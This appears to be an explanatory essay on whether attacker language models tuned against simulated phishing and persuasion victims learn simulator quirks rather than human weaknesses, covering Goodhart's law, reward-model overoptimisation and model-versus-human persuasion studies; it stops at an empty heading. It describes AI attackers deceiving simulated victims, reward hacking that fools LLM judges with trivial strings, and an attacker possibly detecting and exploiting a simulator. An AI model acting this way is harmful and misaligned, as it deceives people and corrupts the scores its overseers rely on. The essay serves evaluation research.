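# Do attack models tuned on simulated victims learn to exploit the simulator rather than people?

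## What is a simulated victim, and why are attackers tuned against one?

Social engineering means deceiving a person, instead of breaking into a machine, to get access to an account, a secret or money. The attacker poses as a bank, a recruiter or a colleague and asks for something, such as a password or a payment. Phishing is the most common kind. *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) defines it as a tactic that persuades victims, usually by email, telephone or text message, to take an action that runs malicious code or discloses sensitive information. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person, using details of their work or interests.

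Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write these messages and keep up the conversation that follows. Testing how well they do it requires a target, and for practical reasons the target is now often another language model. In these experiments, a language model called the attacker model tries to deceive or persuade a simulated victim, which is a program (usually a second language model with written instructions) that plays the target. A scorer turns the exchange into a number. Researchers who study persuasion rather than fraud tend to call the simulated victim the persuadee, though "simulated listener" is plainer. A model that plays the user of an ordinary AI assistant is called a user simulator.

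### One simulated attack from start to finish

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta used such a set-up to test the company's Llama 3 models. A language model first invents a victim with an occupation, interests, a place to live and a cultural background, and another model plays that person. The attacker model opens the conversation, tries to build rapport, and works towards a harmful goal, such as getting the victim to download and open a malicious attachment. The two models take turns replying, and a judge model then grades the whole exchange.

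Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, write the victim's part as a function. In slightly simplified notation, the reply at turn $i$ is

$$V_i = H(C_{i-1}, P)$$

where $C_{i-1}$ is the conversation so far and $P$ is a written description of the victim's personality. The attacker's turn has the same form, with a goal in place of the personality. The formula is useful mainly for what it leaves out. Apart from the habits of the underlying model, everything that makes this victim a particular person sits in a paragraph of text. There is no bank balance behind the replies, and no colleague at the next desk to ask.

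The simulation also needs a rule for when the conversation ends. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), it ends when the scam succeeds, the victim explicitly detects it, the turns run out or the interaction breaks down. Kumarage and colleagues simply ran ten turns.

Tests with simulated victims score attacks in different ways. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki, 2025) has the victim model rate, from 1 to 10, how likely it would be to click on a link. In *Make Me Pay*, a test in Inspect, the British government's open-source evaluation framework, a "con-artist" model talks to a "mark" model that starts with $100. The main score is the share of conversations in which the mark donates any money. The mark has three versions, and the default is cautious and rational. The "guarded" mark is warned that the other party will try to deceive it and is told to give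 nothing away, while the "generous" mark has the goal of giving the money away as soon as possible. The same con-artist could presumably score very low or very high depending on which version the experimenter picks.

A judge model can agree with human graders even if the simulated victim is unrealistic. Wan and colleagues compared their judge with four people, who blindly graded the output of five models on the same ten test cases, and found a strong correlation (r = 0.89). This is decent, though small-scale, support for the judge. But the four people graded how persuasive the attacker looked and were not phished themselves, so the correlation doesn't show that the simulated victim gives in where a person would. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that the simulated victims "may not behave like real people".

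### Why not just use people?

Some researchers test attacks on real people. Heiding et al. (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, sent phishing emails to 101 participants and counted clicks. The click rate was 12% for a control email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with a human in the loop.

Such a study can make only a few comparisons. With 101 people and four kinds of email, there would be about 25 people for each kind if the groups were equal. That is enough to tell 12% from 54%, but far too few to tell 54% from 56%. Comparing a thousand candidate messages at 25 people each would take 25,000 recipients, more than twice the 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, which is already a very large phishing experiment. A simulator needs only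 some computing time to make the same comparison. Wan and colleagues ran 250 test cases for each model and give speed, low cost and standardisation as their reasons for simulating. Sato and colleagues similarly call human studies costly, slow and poorly suited to exploring many attacks under varying conditions.

Consent is the other difficulty. A phishing test measures natural behaviour only if the target does not know about it, and the Dutch civil servants learned about their experiment only after it had ended. Review boards normally allow such deception only if the expected benefits outweigh the risks. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* reports that its phishing test in a Norwegian hospital was cleared by the hospital, the regional medical ethics committees and the national research data centre, and that participants were debriefed.

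Researchers can ask for consent first, as *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) did. Its subjects knew that the messages were simulated and AI-generated, and they rated how convincing each one was. Consent deals with most of the ethical problem but creates a measurement problem, because a forewarned reader's rating doesn't measure whether they would click on a real message. Even with consent, the study's list of risks includes psychological confusion, or a subject later misremembering a simulated message as real. Testing a scam on a language model instead exposes no person to financial loss or distress.

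### Two early designs

*Harnessing large language models to simulate realistic human responses* (Asfour and Murillo, 2023) described the simulation of human responses to social engineering as unexplored. Asfour and Murillo had GPT-4 play people who differed in the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The figures given here come from two student reviews of the paper. Each of the 20 simulated people received the same email three times, for a total of 60 replies. According to *Article #2 Review* (Williams, 2024), the email imitated an Apple security alert and asked for the recipient's current password. The attack succeeded on eight of the 20 agents, according to *Article Review 1*.

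Williams reports success rates of 99% against highly agreeable and highly conscientious personas, 66.6% against neurotic ones, and 0% against open and extraverted ones. The 99% is presumably a loosely rounded 100%, since no group of 60 or fewer replies can produce it (59 out of 60 is 98.3%). If each trait had four personas, the agreeable and conscientious ones would account for all eight successes, leaving none for the neurotic ones.

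A more basic issue is the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. Asfour and Murillo set it to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the 60 replies probably hold little more information than 20 would. They concluded that language models can provide realistic simulations of human responses to such attacks. But the five stages of the study that Williams lists, from experimental design to response analysis, include no comparison group of people, so "realistic" seems to mean that the replies read plausibly.

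Kumarage and colleagues replaced the single email with a conversation. In their simulator, SE-VSim, an attacker model poses as a recruiter, a funding agency or a journalist on a LinkedIn-type messaging service and tries to extract personal data, financial details or intellectual property. The victims again differ in the Big Five, with a high and a low version of each trait. The researchers generated ten malicious conversations for every combination, 900 in all, and added 450 harmless ones for comparison. Two people scored each malicious conversation 3 if the victim gave away sensitive information, 2 if the victim gave nothing away but seemed to believe the attacker and stay open to further contact, and 1 if the victim resisted. GPT-4o-mini scored them as well, and the three annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.796 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

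So the scoring looks sound. Kumarage and colleagues checked the simulated victims against published psychology rather than a group of human targets. Highly conscientious victims fell for the attacks more often. They explain this by citing research showing that conscientious people follow rules and comply with apparent authority, but their own review of earlier work links *low* conscientiousness to phishing risk. Since published findings could support either result, this comparison can't really show that the simulator is wrong.

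GPT-4 in 2023 and Mixtral, the model behind SE-VSim, both portrayed conscientious people as easy victims, which is suggestive. Real conscientious people may be easy victims too, or a model playing someone organised and prompt, as SE-VSim describes them, may treat the attacker's request as one more task to finish on time. Simulations alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that SE-VSim covers only its fixed cover stories and omits attacks that rely on long reconnaissance or combine social with technical methods. They also note that its victim profiles do not model digital literacy, impulsiveness or situational stress, and may not cover all the relevant personality types. The underlying models are prone to hallucination (making things up) and to sycophancy (going along with whoever is talking to them). Sycophancy is the greater concern in a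 simulated victim, because the scorer counts going along with the attacker as success.

### Scoring, selecting and training

In both designs, the researchers used the simulator to measure attacks. They fixed the attack, or the attacker's instructions, and recorded what happened. Meta's developers did the same in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), where a judge model counted 24% of attempts by Llama 3 70B as successful and 14% of those by the larger Llama 3 405B. Llama 3 70B was also both the victim and the judge, so one would want to see the ranking repeated on people before reading much into it. A faulty simulator used this way can give a badly wrong number, but it doesn't change the attacks.

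The score begins to shape the attacks once researchers use it to decide which ones to keep. The simplest method is best-of-n selection. The attacker model writes n candidate messages, the scorer rates them all, and the researcher keeps the top one. This doesn't train the attacker model. Raising n from 5 to 5,000 turns a mild filter into a severe one.

Genetic search repeats the selection over many generations and makes changes in between. In Sato and colleagues' version, the highest-scoring strategies pass unchanged into the next generation, and a language model produces the rest by merging two successful strategies or altering one. The search changes the written phishing strategies but not the model's internal parameters.

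Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, including in new conversations. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) uses it to train a defender against simulated social engineering. At each turn, the defender gains reward for verifying and cross-checking and loses it for dangerous steps such as transferring funds. It also gets a final reward that depends on whether the attack worked. An attacker model could be trained the same way, with a reward for the victim's compliance.

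Selection and training, unlike scoring alone, can overfit attacks to the simulator's peculiarities. Any simulator will overrate some messages and underrate others. These errors stay scattered when a researcher only scores a fixed set of messages, but when the researcher keeps the highest scorers, the overrated messages are the most likely to remain. This effect grows with optimisation pressure, meaning the number of candidates, generations or training steps the attacks have gone through.

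This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure. A school that drills its pupils on past papers can raise their exam results much faster than their knowledge. Researchers have formalized the law to work out when and how badly a measure diverges from the real aim.

Researchers measure an attacker's success against the simulator, but the quantity of interest is its success against people. A simulator quirk is a feature of a message that changes the simulator's response without changing people's responses in the same way. It might be a phrase that a model treats as proof of good faith but a person skims past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tuning raises an attacker model's success rate against its simulated victim from 20% to 60%, a simulator gain of 40 percentage points. If its success rate against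 people rises from 15% to 50%, the human gain is 35 points, and the tuning has mostly found human weaknesses. If the rate against people rises only from 15% to 17%, the tuning has mostly found weaknesses in the simulator. A researcher who tests only on the simulator can't distinguish these cases, because the success rate there is 60% in both.

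## Why does optimisation seek out a simulator's errors?

A simulated victim's score for a message $x$ has two parts:

$$S(x) = H(x) + e(x)$$

$H(x)$ is the effect the message would have on people, and $e(x)$ is the simulator's error, $S(x) - H(x)$. A simulator quirk makes $e$ large. The researcher sees only $S$, so a message can score highest because it would work on people, because the simulator overrates it, or, most often, partly for both reasons. Choosing the message with the highest $S$ therefore tends to select one with a high $e$, even if the simulator is right on average.

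*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n selection to the winner's curse in auctions. Every bidder estimates what the item is worth, and the highest bid usually comes from someone who guessed too high. A large overestimate becomes more likely with more bidders, just as the simulator is more likely to greatly overrate a message when there are more candidates.

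How much of a high score is real depends on how widely the errors vary. Suppose $H$ and $e$ are independent, follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and average zero. Then a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the expected effect on people behind a score of $s$:

$$E[H \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{\mathrm{Var}(H) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

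Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the errors have the same variance as the real effects, half of any high score reflects real effects, but only a quarter does if the errors have three times the variance.

### A worked example

Let $H$ and $e$ both have a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and $S$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the best of 10 messages scores 1.54 × 1.414 = 2.18 on average. Half of that score comes from $H$, so $H$ averages 1.09. The largest of 100 draws averages 2.51, which gives $S$ = 3.55 and $H$ = 1.77. The simulator overstates the effect by a factor of two in both cases, but the best of 100 messages still moves people more, on average, than the best of 10.

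Now suppose 1% of messages contain a phrase that adds 10 points to the simulator's score but has no effect on people. With 10 candidates, the chance that none contains the phrase is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, so the winner is usually selected as before. With 100 candidates, that chance is only 37%. In the other 63% of cases, a message with the phrase almost certainly wins, whether or not it would work on people.

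| Candidates | Mean $S$, no phrase | Mean $H$, no phrase | Mean $S$, with phrase | Mean $H$, with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.89 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 9.83 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 12.13 | 1.06 |

As the number of candidates rises from 10 to 100, the mean score more than doubles, while the effect on people falls by about a fifth. A researcher who looked only at the simulator would think the search was working well.

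The recovery in the last row happens because about ten of the 1,000 candidates carry the phrase, and the search chooses among those ten on everything else. The search amounts to a best-of-10 with 990 messages wasted. A quirk with a fixed value therefore does limited damage. The recovery would not happen if the phrase earned more points each time it was repeated.

Even at the bottom of the dip, the chosen messages beat an untuned one, for which $H$ averages zero, but this isn't guaranteed. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common (49% each) and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, while the third is rare (2%) and has a true acceptability of 0.4. An irrelevant feature lifts the rare output's score to 0.64, just above the best output's 0.62. If we apply best-of-n to these numbers, average acceptability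 rises from 0.74 for a single random output to about 0.81 for the best of 10, then falls to about 0.47 for the best of 100, which is worse than no selection.

### Do real scorers have quirks this large?

The ten-point phrase is invented, but some real scorers have a similar flaw. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found it by accident while using reinforcement learning to train a model to answer reasoning questions. A judge model compared each answer with a reference solution and gave a reward for a match. The training collapsed. The model's answers shrank to a few opening words with no reasoning, and the judge kept marking them correct.

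Zhao and colleagues then tried ten trivial strings, such as punctuation marks and stock openers, on a range of judges. The weakness was common but far from universal. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted these non-answers 66% of the time on average, while OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time. Retraining can reduce the weakness. After Zhao and colleagues retrained two models on 20,000 extra examples of empty openers marked as wrong, those models accepted almost none of the strings.

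These figures show that language models acting as scorers can make very large errors on inputs that rarely occur in normal use, and that training can find those inputs without anyone looking for them. They were measured on a judge that checks answers against a reference, not on a simulated victim, so they don't estimate a phishing success rate.

Milder quirks turn up in reward models, which developers train on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to any response containing an apology. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a reward model for harmlessness rewarded refusals to answer innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, which was not used in the training, penalised the same refusals.

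### The variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies four ways a measure can diverge from a goal under optimisation: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Here the goal is $H$ and the measure is $S$.

In regressional Goodhart, the score is the goal plus random noise, as in the left half of the table. Suppose a researcher has a simulator rate a thousand drafts of a fake delivery notice. The ratings are a little erratic, so the winning draft wins partly by luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, suggests that this variant is the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Halving the score, as in the worked example, corrects the researcher's estimate of how well the draft works, but the same draft still wins.

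In the extremal variant, selection pushes messages into a range where the earlier relationship between score and effect no longer holds. One or two correct personal details might make a phishing email more convincing to both people and the simulator. A heavily tuned email might contain fifteen, and a person would start to wonder how a stranger knows all this, while the simulator might keep raising the score. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for reward models. If longer answers were better in all of a model's training data, the model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

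Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a thing that accompanies success without causing it. People who are becoming persuaded tend to keep replying, so successful conversations may well be long. A scorer fitted to records of such conversations could learn to reward length, and an attacker model tuned on it would learn to drag conversations out without persuading anyone. An attacker model can also manipulate the measure more directly. If the scorer counts a particular word as agreement, the attacker model can score well by getting the simulated victim to use that word in another context.

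The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A red-teaming contractor whose fee depended on successful simulated attacks would have a similar reason to choose gullible simulated victims, and the "generous" mark in *Make Me Pay* shows how easy they are to make. The attacker model could also be the second party, if it worked out that it was talking to a simulator and tailored its messages accordingly. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, but those were GPT-3 models, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

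The variants often occur together, and a tuning run won't directly show which one is present. For prediction, knowing how often very large errors occur may be more useful than identifying the variant.

### Large errors and small ones

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, start from the same sum of true value and error and study what happens as optimisation increases without limit. If the two are independent and the error is light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are vanishingly rare, the true value keeps rising. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more likely, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the true value may end up no higher than it would be without optimisation.

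*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion and also describes a worse case. When errors are normally distributed, score and goal remain correlated among the top scorers, though the correlation slowly fades. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, this correlation turns negative, so a higher score predicts a worse result.

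To see whether real errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two reward models and searched one of the models directly for high-scoring strings. The scores looked light-tailed in most of the samples, and the search found only modest scores. This is decent evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument. But they point out that light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and that the errors are probably not independent of true value. A simulated victim is also a different kind of scorer from either reward model, so its errors may not have the same distribution.

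A fixed scale, such as the 1-to-10 click rating in Sato and colleagues' search, limits the size of a simulator's errors but doesn't prevent quirks. If a certain phrase raises any message's rating to 10, a weak message containing it ties with the best one.

### How the gap grows as tuning continues

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements. Fitting a curve takes a great many human judgments, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised answers against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold score changed. The proxy score corresponds to $S$ and the gold score to $H$.

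The gold score $R$ followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

"Bon" stands for best-of-n and "RL" for reinforcement learning. The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the model's original ones. $R$ is zero at the start, $\alpha$ sets how steeply the curve rises, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it later declines. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is 1.18 at 10 candidates, 1.90 at 100 and 3.16 at 60,000. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Past the peak, further optimisation raises the proxy score but lowers the gold score.

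Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it held when they checked it at 60,000. They found that larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and that more training data also helped. Independent normal noise alone would never make the gold score fall, so they attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant.

Later work supports the general pattern but is less clear about the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score. But a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence for the logarithm.

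*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as inevitable for best-of-n and related methods, and Khalaf and colleagues' abstract uses the same word. But their theorem allows the true reward to rise and then fall, fall and then rise, fall throughout, or rise throughout. Even these four patterns seem to need a further assumption, because in the worked example with the ten-point phrase, $H$ rises, falls and rises again.

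The newest revision concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They conclude that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. While $K$ is below about $\log M$, more optimisation helps. Beyond that, only more data does, and it helps slowly. By the bare formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. A simulated victim that consists of a prompt and a personality description doesn't fit the formula at all, because nobody has trained it on comparisons of how people react to attacks. There is no $M$ from which to work out how much tuning it can bear.

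*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model repeatedly and found that overoptimisation shrank, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

A weakness of all these experiments is that the "people" were models. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. *Better Call Reward* (2026) at least has a firmer measure, because it trained a model on legal questions with known answers. At three early points in training, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.34 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 44% to 33%. That sample is small (correct answers fell from 42 to 28), but the finished model did even worse. On 320 held-out questions, it got 141 wrong that the original model had got right, and corrected only 4 of the original's errors. Its answers had also grown longer, with more citations and more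 legalese.

The early decline came at a KL divergence below 0.01, which is tiny compared with the range in Gao and colleagues' curves. They had already warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, and this result supports their warning. A researcher can't assume that an attacker model hasn't overfitted just because it has stayed close to where it started.

### Inaccurate is not the same as overfitted

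A simulator can be badly wrong without the attack model overfitting to it. Suppose a simulated victim gives in 30 percentage points more often than people do, whatever the message. If tuning the attack model raises the simulated victim's compliance rate from 50% to 70%, the rate among people rises from 20% to 40%. The simulator's error is 30 points before and after tuning, but it ranks the messages correctly, and compliance rises by 20 points for both.

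Overfitting is a gap that grows with optimisation pressure because the tuning selects for errors. In the worked example, raising the number of candidates from 10 to 100 widens the gap between mean $S$ and mean $H$ from 1.09 to 1.77 without the phrase, and from 1.94 to 7.12 with it. The overfitting is mild without the phrase, since mean $H$ still rises, though by less than mean $S$, but with the phrase mean $H$ falls. Some researchers reserve "Goodharting" for this kind of reversal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as early improvement followed by decline past some threshold. That definition is too narrow here, because an attacker model whose training has mostly taught it simulator quirks can still be getting slightly better at deceiving people.

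A simulator that merely doubled every real effect would also show a widening gap between simulator gain and human gain, even though it has no quirks and selecting with it would always find the message that works best on people. A falling ratio of human gain to simulator gain is a much better sign of quirks than a large gap. With the doubling simulator, the ratio would stay at one half however hard the researcher selected. With the ten-point phrase, it drops from 0.34 at 10 candidates to 0.10 at 100.

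### Why accuracy on ordinary messages is not enough

A check of the simulator against people before tuning could easily miss the error caused by the phrase, even though that error ruins a best-of-100 search. Suppose a researcher draws random pairs of messages from the worked example and measures how often the simulator picks the one that moves people more. It is right for 75% of pairs when no messages contain the phrase and 74.5% when some do. The drop is small because only about 2% of pairs contain the phrase, and the simulator is still right on half of those by chance. A check on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it couldn't detect the difference.

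In Zhao and colleagues' results, one specialised judge tied for the closest agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 out of a possible 1. On one test set, it still accepted several of the trivial strings more than 10% of the time. Ordinary answers hardly ever consist of a punctuation mark, so agreement on ordinary answers is almost no evidence of how a judge will treat the trivial strings.

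Even a high correlation between the measure and the goal can limit how selective one can safely be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, if the errors are thick-tailed, a correlation of 0.9 justifies narrowing the candidates only down to about the top half, and 0.99 to about the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1%, roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits would be far too strict for normally distributed errors, but a researcher usually doesn't know which kind the simulator makes.

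Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The models' accuracy predicted fairly well how much of the possible gain survived optimisation, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but models of similar accuracy could give quite different results. For reinforcement learning, the most informative checks used answers that already ranked near the top, as one would expect, since harder optimisation ends up among those answers.

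*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that a scorer must stay reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation will seek out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) quantifies this as the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and on the outputs of the optimised model. For a simulated victim, a researcher could measure the first accuracy before any tuning, but measuring the second requires human reactions to the tuned messages, which do not exist until after tuning.

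## Where do simulated victims respond differently from people?

A simulator quirk can sit in the underlying language model, in the role that the researcher writes for it, or in the scorer.

Habits from the underlying model's training carry over into every role. A sycophantic chatbot, for example, will probably stay sycophantic as a victim, and other chatbots with similar training may share the habit. The role consists of a profile and some rules, and the rules determine whether the victim volunteers information and what it does when undecided. The "guarded" and "generous" marks in *Make Me Pay* show how much a few lines of instructions can matter. The scorer can go wrong even if the victim's replies are perfectly realistic, for instance by counting a "yes" as compliance whatever the context.

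Each source of difference needs a different fix, but comparing a simulator with people usually shows only the combined effect of all the sources. To separate them, a researcher has to change one and keep the others fixed.

### Arguments that changed a real person's mind

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds, so the forum is a large public record of which replies persuaded which people.

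Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used this record to test eight language models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5. They took 2,262 posts with at least one reply that had earned a delta without further back-and-forth, and paired each of these successful replies with a random unsuccessful reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. The models played the original poster, saw one reply at a time, and answered whether it had changed their view.

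The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the model and the poster agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Exactly half of these replies had earned a delta, so random guesses would be right half the time, whatever share of them were yes. Therefore $p_e$ is 0.5, and κ is twice the accuracy minus one.

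Agreement with the original posters ranged from κ = 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to κ = 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Their accuracies were 54% and 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The models made similar numbers of errors but of different kinds. GLM-4.7 was the most resistant, rejecting 62% of the replies that had changed the poster's mind. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the most receptive, accepting 84% of the successful replies but also 75% of the unsuccessful ones. GPT-4o-mini and the larger of two Qwen models were also resistant, while GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Qwen were receptive. MiniMax-M2.5 made both kinds of error equally often, but it was inconsistent, giving the same answer in all three runs for only 58.5% of replies.

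Using these models to estimate how often the replies succeed would give 33% with GLM-4.7 and 80% with Gemini, when the true figure is 50% by construction. A simulator that accepts too many messages can still rank them correctly, but these models don't rank them well either. Because there are equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies, κ equals the acceptance rate for successful replies minus the rate for unsuccessful ones. Even GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, accepted successful replies only 18 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones.

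### Which cues move people and which move models

Chen and colleagues then fitted one logistic regression to the posters' decisions and another to the pooled decisions of the eight models, using the same nine features of the text. An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature is associated with more persuasion, and below 1 with less. The ratios appear to be per standard deviation of each feature. An asterisk marks ratios that are not statistically significant.

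| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary in the reply that differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Lists and other formatting in the reply | 1.06* | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99* | 1.16 |

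Longer replies and replies with links persuaded both people and models more often, and these were the strongest cues for both. The clearest difference is that replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post persuaded people more often but models less often. If a reply starts with an even chance of success, increasing its new vocabulary by one standard deviation raises that chance to about 53% with a person and lowers it to about 48% with a model.

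Those effects are small, but their opposite signs matter for tuning. An attacker model tuned against such a simulator might learn to repeat the victim's own words, which would make it slightly worse at persuading people if the associations are causal. However, the measure counts words, not ideas, so a reply that makes an old point in new words counts as novel. In a second regression with 40 features, a related measure of shared content words predicted neither people's decisions nor the models', although many of those features overlap so heavily that the individual coefficients are hard to interpret.

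The odds ratios for formatting are almost identical for models and people, so formatting is a weaker example of a difference than the paper's abstract suggests when it lists it among the cues that models favour. The model odds ratio is statistically significant and the human one just misses significance, which is unsurprising because the models made eight times as many decisions.

An attacker can't change the original post, but the length effect may matter to whoever writes the simulated victim's profile. If a long statement of opinion makes a model harder to persuade, a long personality description might too.

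Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label each reply as an appeal to reason, emotion, credibility, or some combination. Purely emotional replies changed the poster's mind 42% of the time, but the models accepted only 24% of them on average. This was the largest gap between people and models, though it rests on only about 60 replies. The roughly 900 replies that combined all three appeals succeeded 57% of the time with people and 66% with models. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. The evidence on credibility is harder to interpret, because half of the models were receptive in general and might have accepted too many replies of any kind. Replies that appealed only to credibility had similar success rates with people and models (31% and 30%), but there were only about a dozen of them.

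Scammers use fear and sympathy as well as false credentials. If this pattern holds for scams, tuning attacks on such a simulator would favour false credentials and discard some emotional messages that would have worked on people.

### Models resemble one another more than they resemble people

Agreement between pairs of models ranged from κ = 0.190 to κ = 0.548, and every pair agreed more closely than any model did with the posters.

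The lowest κ, between GLM-4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, understates how similar the two models are. GLM-4.7 accepted 33% of replies and Gemini accepted 80%, and at those rates κ cannot exceed about 0.22. The published figures imply that Gemini accepted about 97% of the replies that GLM-4.7 accepted. So the two disagree mainly about how persuasive a reply has to be, more than about which replies are persuasive.

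Using several simulators protects against the quirks of any one of them, but not against errors they share. If their errors were independent, averaging over a panel would cancel most of them, and an attack that succeeded only through one model's quirk would fail on the others. Averaging wouldn't remove shared errors, so an attack tuned against one model could pass a cross-simulator test by exploiting the same error in each, even if it wouldn't work on people.

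### Would another person have done better?

Each label in this data is a single poster's decision. *Change My View?* (2026), which uses deltas to study how well models forecast persuasion, calls the delta an idiosyncratic signal that almost certainly understates smaller shifts of view. A poster who is half persuaded might not award one. Chen and colleagues add that a poster who was persuaded only after further discussion counts as unpersuaded by the first reply.

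A κ of 0.178 is hard to judge without knowing how well a second person does at the same task. Chen and colleagues don't report this. Their human annotators checked the labels for topic and type of appeal, but not the deltas. Hidey and McKeown's *Persuasive Influence Detection* did assess how well novices predict persuasiveness in online discussions, and a similar test on the 3,016 pairs would provide that comparison. If other people also got about 59% right, GPT-5.5's errors would reflect the difficulty of guessing a stranger's reaction from two pieces of text rather than a flaw specific to models.

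The same doubt applies to the agreement between models. Two human bystanders might also agree with each other more than with the poster, because both would judge the poster's argument without knowing them.

The reversed cue is harder to explain as label noise. Random errors in the labels pull an odds ratio towards 1 but not past it, so they would make people's preference for new vocabulary look weaker than it is, but wouldn't reverse the effect in the models. The novelty result is therefore more informative about tuning than the headline κ, even with the reservations about how well it measures novelty.

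### One model, two roles

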